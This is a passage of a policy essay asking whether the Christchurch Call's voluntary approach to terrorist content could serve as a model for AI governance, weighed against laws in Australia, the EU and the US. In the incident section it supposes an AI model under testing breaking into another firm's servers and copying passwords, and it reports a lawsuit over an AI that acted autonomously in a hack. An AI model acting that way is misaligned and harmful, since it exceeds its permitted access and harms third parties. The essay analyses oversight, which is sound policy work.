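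Writers in the online publication Tech Policy Press then debated what the change should mean. Rachel Wolbers, who had studied the Call's future on a fellowship in New Zealand, welcomed the end of government funding. According to Howell and Potgieter, she thought such bodies must support themselves and keep some independence from both governments and industry. Badiei replied three weeks later that leaving government was not enough. She wanted the Call's whole community to take charge of it, with written roles for each group, a formal commitment to the civil society network and a say in choosing the foundation's board.

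Badiei's model was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. It began under contract to the US government and became independent in 2016, after its members had settled their roles and agreed on ways to hold it to account. ICANN is a useful model for elections and bylaws but a less useful one for power, because it coordinates a system that everyone online needs, whereas a company can ignore the Call's board. Badiei's reforms would give civil society a fairer share of decisions but wouldn't make those decisions more binding. They would also make it harder for donors to steer the foundation, which matters because some of the expected donors are the companies whose conduct it is meant to improve.

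### Law as the alternative

Australia's parliament instead passed a law on "abhorrent violent material", such as footage of a murder filmed by the killer, within weeks of the Christchurch attack and before the Call existed. Companies that failed to remove such material quickly faced heavy fines, and individuals could go to prison. A law can evidently be quicker than a voluntary agreement. But Ardern had worried about regulating "in haste", and a parliament working that fast has little time to consult anyone, though the Call's founders also consulted very little despite taking longer.

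Later events in Australia show both the strength and the limits of legal orders. After Buffalo, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order a service to remove seriously harmful content within 24 hours, sent notices to sites around the world. The millions of views on Streamable suggest that such orders, like GIFCT's alerts, tend to arrive after the content has spread. In 2024 the commissioner tried to make X, formerly Twitter, remove material worldwide. A federal judge granted a temporary order but then ruled for X, so the material stayed available outside Australia. Meta, TikTok and Google had removed it everywhere. Howell and Potgieter consider it debatable whether those companies acted because of the commissioner or because of voluntary codes like the Call.

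In June 2023, the same month as Ardern's article, New Zealand officials proposed an independent regulator for online and traditional media. Industry groups would write codes of practice for the regulator to approve, and large or risky platforms would have to follow them or face penalties. A new government dropped the plan in May 2024, before it could be tested. Howell and Potgieter argue that it would have been "largely impotent", because most of what New Zealanders see online comes from companies abroad that have little reason to study the rules of such a small market. In 2019 local internet providers blocked the Christchurch video within minutes, but New Zealand had no power over copies on foreign servers.

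They conclude that international efforts like the Call "may provide some controls", but that New Zealand gains only "so long as the self-regulatory processes of the Call are effective", which they do not test. They also expect New Zealand to benefit from laws that larger jurisdictions such as the European Union impose on the same companies. They are therefore arguing against a small country legislating alone, and their argument depends on larger ones continuing to legislate.

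Britain's response to the Buffalo attack shows how regulation and voluntary cooperation can work together. As their regulator, Ofcom questioned Twitch, TikTok and the video site BitChute about their systems, and decided against formal investigations. The law let Ofcom demand answers after the attack, a power the Call has never had, but for most other services Ofcom had to rely on their willingness to talk. It also found the voluntary networks valuable because they could share hashes across companies and borders within hours.

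## Would the same method work for AI?

Even if the Call has done everything Ardern claimed, her conclusion still depends on AI being a similar enough problem. Other websites reposted or excerpted her article, but no one seems to have published a substantial reply. The relevant objections come mostly from people writing about AI governance in general.

### AI inside the Call

Ardern's case is easiest to make where AI is a new way to create or spread the content that the Call already targets. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call in November 2023. Governments and companies declared then that, without safeguards, terrorists would inevitably weaponise advanced AI. Tech Against Terrorism estimated, according to Axios, that people were creating about 5,000 pieces of AI-generated terrorist content a week. AI also threatens hash-sharing, because a newly generated image has no match in the database.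 Ardern also expected AI to help by spotting extremist material faster than human moderators and sparing them some of the worst of it.

The Christchurch Call has since partnered with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded to make safety software freely available. ROOST launched at the 2025 AI summit in Paris with tools for finding and reporting child sexual abuse material. The partners want to give smaller services similar tools for extremist content. Services like Streamable, where the Buffalo video spread, might benefit. The partnership announcement includes plans but no results.

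In November 2026 the Call's foundation and the VOX-Pol Institute, which studies online extremism, released a report on how violent groups use AI. It covers Salafi-jihadists, the violent extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks that pursue extreme violence for nihilistic reasons. VOX-Pol (2026) argues that safety tests built around a model's general capabilities will "miss the mark", and that evaluators should work with specialists to find out which tools each type of group uses and why. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb might still translate a group's propaganda. The Call's community has this expertise, and AI developers probably need it. But if even extremist groups need separate evaluations, a body that dealt with AI in general would need many more kinds of specialist than the Call has.

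Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025, and GIFCT ran a working group on AI that year, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). AI developers are evidently willing to join voluntary bodies and help with a problem they already want solved. None of this work requires them to delay a model or keep it off the market.

### How AI differs from an attack video

Almost nobody defends the Christchurch video. People disagree much more about which effects of AI are harmful, and some governments consider restrictions harmful in themselves. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, said that restricting AI "would mean paralysing one of the most promising technologies" in generations, according to the Institute of Directors' *The AI guardrails schism*.

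Members of the Call have also disagreed. Before the war with Iran, the US Department of War pressed AI companies to allow widespread military use of their systems. Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, while OpenAI accepted broad "lawful" uses (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, 2026, *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*). The United States, Anthropic and OpenAI had all joined the Call, but agreeing about terrorist content did not help them agree about how the military could use AI.

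Defenders of Ardern's argument can answer that the Call began with a problem on which nearly everyone agreed and expanded from there, without trying to settle every argument about the internet. An AI version could begin with models that help people make biological weapons, or with AI-generated images of child abuse. A series of such agreements might cover much of what people fear about AI, but it would still leave out military use and the speed at which companies build more capable systems, which was the main concern of the Future of Life Institute's letter.

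Deciding whether to release an AI model also differs from deciding whether to remove a video. A moderator looking at an attack video knows what it is, can delete it in seconds, and can restore it if the deletion was a mistake. A company deciding whether to release a model has to predict what millions of people will do with it, and sometimes what the model will do by itself. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and the company can't take those copies back.

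The best reply here is that developers know things that regulators do not. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Donald Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he said it was "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models". Rules written without developers' help would probably be bad. But a drug company also knows more about its new drug than any regulator does, and it still has to submit its trial data and wait for a decision. Developers' knowledge is a reason to involve them in writing the rules, but it does not show that they should make the final decision.

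Cost may matter more than either of these differences. A platform earns almost nothing from footage of a massacre, so removing it costs little beyond staff and software. Under the Call, companies agreed only to review their algorithms, which are closer to their main business. By contrast, an AI developer that holds back a new model gives up sales and lets its rivals catch up.

Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist and one of the academics writing about military AI, made a similar point about a global agreement to slow AI development, though he was not discussing Ardern's article. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), he contrasted the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Paris Agreement on climate change. He said the Montreal Protocol succeeded in a case where there was "a clear alternative" and action cost much less. He would "love to see" an agreement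 on AI but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate.

Her method could still help, because a company might be glad to slow down if its rivals did the same, and a joint commitment is one way to arrange that. By September 2026 the heads of AI companies were calling for international cooperation to slow development. But a developer has far more to gain from secretly breaking a promise about AI than a platform has from leaving an attack video online, so each company will want proof that the others are keeping their word. Peer pressure at a leaders' meeting cannot provide that proof, but outside inspectors might if companies had to let them in.

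China is the hardest case for the Call's approach to membership. The Call could manage without China because YouTube can delete a video whatever the Chinese government thinks. But if Western developers agree not to build a certain AI system, a Chinese developer can still build it, and fear of this makes Western developers less likely to agree. Ardern's view that non-members can follow the Call's standards without joining is reasonable for removing videos, but much less plausible for limits on AI development that a government may see as a military disadvantage.

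A better reply would be to start from a shared danger instead of requiring shared values. Governments and AI companies did this in November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration that sets no conditions about human rights or an open internet. Bahrain signed it, but China and the United States did not. Since the United States also stayed out, differences over values cannot be the only obstacle.

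### An AI incident, step by step

A hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to new demands for safety measures in 2026. A class action blames OpenAI and argues that it is no excuse that the company's AI acted autonomously, Duball reported. In a similar case, a developer might discover that a model it is testing has broken into another firm's servers and copied passwords. The Call's founders agreed on a harm to address, brought the parties together and obtained commitments, and its members later added an alert procedure and reviews. How far would those steps help in such a case?

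People would readily agree that a break-in is harmful, but deciding which incidents are serious would take longer. GIFCT's conditions for an alert are that an attack has happened and a video of it is spreading, both of which outsiders can see. To judge a break-in by an AI model, outsiders would have to know whether someone had told the model to do it and whether it was likely to do so again, and the evidence would be in the developer's own records. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Paris Call's signatories only recognise "the value" of aligning how they classify incidents.

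Bringing the parties together would probably also work for AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not, but they belong to a separate accord between AI companies and the White House. A Chinese developer would be in neither group.

The commitments are weaker. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, but did not promise to use them in any particular circumstances. After the break-in, the developer might have to stop work on its most valuable model because of an event that could turn out to be a one-off. Its staff could reasonably disagree about whether to stop, and its competitors would carry on.

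In an alert, the developer could tell other companies which weakness the model had exploited and which accounts it had reached, so that they could check their own systems, much as GIFCT's members check hashes. But while news of a mass shooting gets out within minutes, the developer might be the only one that knew about the break-in, and reporting it would invite lawsuits and bad publicity. A voluntary system is most likely to fail at this step, because nothing else in the procedure can start until the developer reports the break-in. After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents.

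A review would run into the same problem. According to Duball, the New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. A review that relied on what the company chose to share could easily have missed this. The Paris Call's governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would help, but a regulator or court can also demand the emails.

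### Agreements and rules in 2026

Macron, who had launched the Christchurch Call with Ardern, hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call. Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). One of the civil society groups was LawZero, which Ardern advises. The list stayed open, and the Dutch version from the next day has nine companies and nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added.

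The text rests on the same premise as Ardern's article, that no state or company can manage these risks alone. It is firmer than the Christchurch Call in one respect, because its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Elsewhere it is very cautious. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it.

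The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth. The US treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It is too early to judge the Paris Call's results, but it shows that Macron could still bring together governments, AI companies and civil society for this purpose, as Ardern had said was possible.

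The ability to bring people together no longer seems scarce, however. In September 2026 leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign the appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 4 December King Charles presented ten principles for "human-centred" AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Much of the work took place in "confidential discussions", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), which recalls the complaints about how the Christchurch Call's founders wrote its text.

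The White House accord, also from September, sets deadlines, which both the Christchurch Call and the Paris Call lack. Six companies, including Google and Meta, promised to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to follow by the end of January. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

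Trump called the accord "morally binding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, also described its deadlines as binding, but added that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed one. The commitments are therefore still voluntary, though much easier to check than the Christchurch Call's. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation but found that it left other questions unanswered. The accord also falls short of the multistakeholder cooperation Ardern recommended, because it is an agreement between one government and a group of companies.

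The same administration has used much more forceful methods. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government before release. Just Security noted that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and argued that the president could not create it without statutory authority. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), within weeks the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from the public, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The essay presents these events as confirming its author's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the order really set up involuntary licensing.

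The framework was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials had a leading model withdrawn within weeks of the order, which weakens Ardern's premise that governments cannot keep up. The episode also supports her concern about how people make the rules, since Axios' *AI+ Government* described "case-by-case interventions without clear rules" and outsiders can hardly contest standards they are not allowed to read.

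The European Union chose public, binding regulation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some uses of AI, including emotion recognition at work. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that break the rules can be fined. Google and Meta, which could stay out of the Paris Call, must follow the Act for the models they offer in Europe.

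The history of the EU's AI Act still gives Ardern some support, because the law adapted to a new technology but needed years to do it. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. As of 2025, the Act was not due to apply in full until August 2026, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

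Some of the Call's admirers want to combine the two approaches. In April 2026 Lensen and colleagues, academics at New Zealand universities, proposed that their country use its reputation from the Christchurch Call to lead a similar effort on AI. They did not discuss Ardern's article. They want safeguards that include watermarks, audits for bias, standards for reporting environmental impact and mandatory human oversight. They also criticise their government's "light-touch" reliance on existing rules, but do not explain who would enforce the oversight requirement. A coalition could agree on what human oversight should involve, but its members would have to pass laws to make it compulsory.
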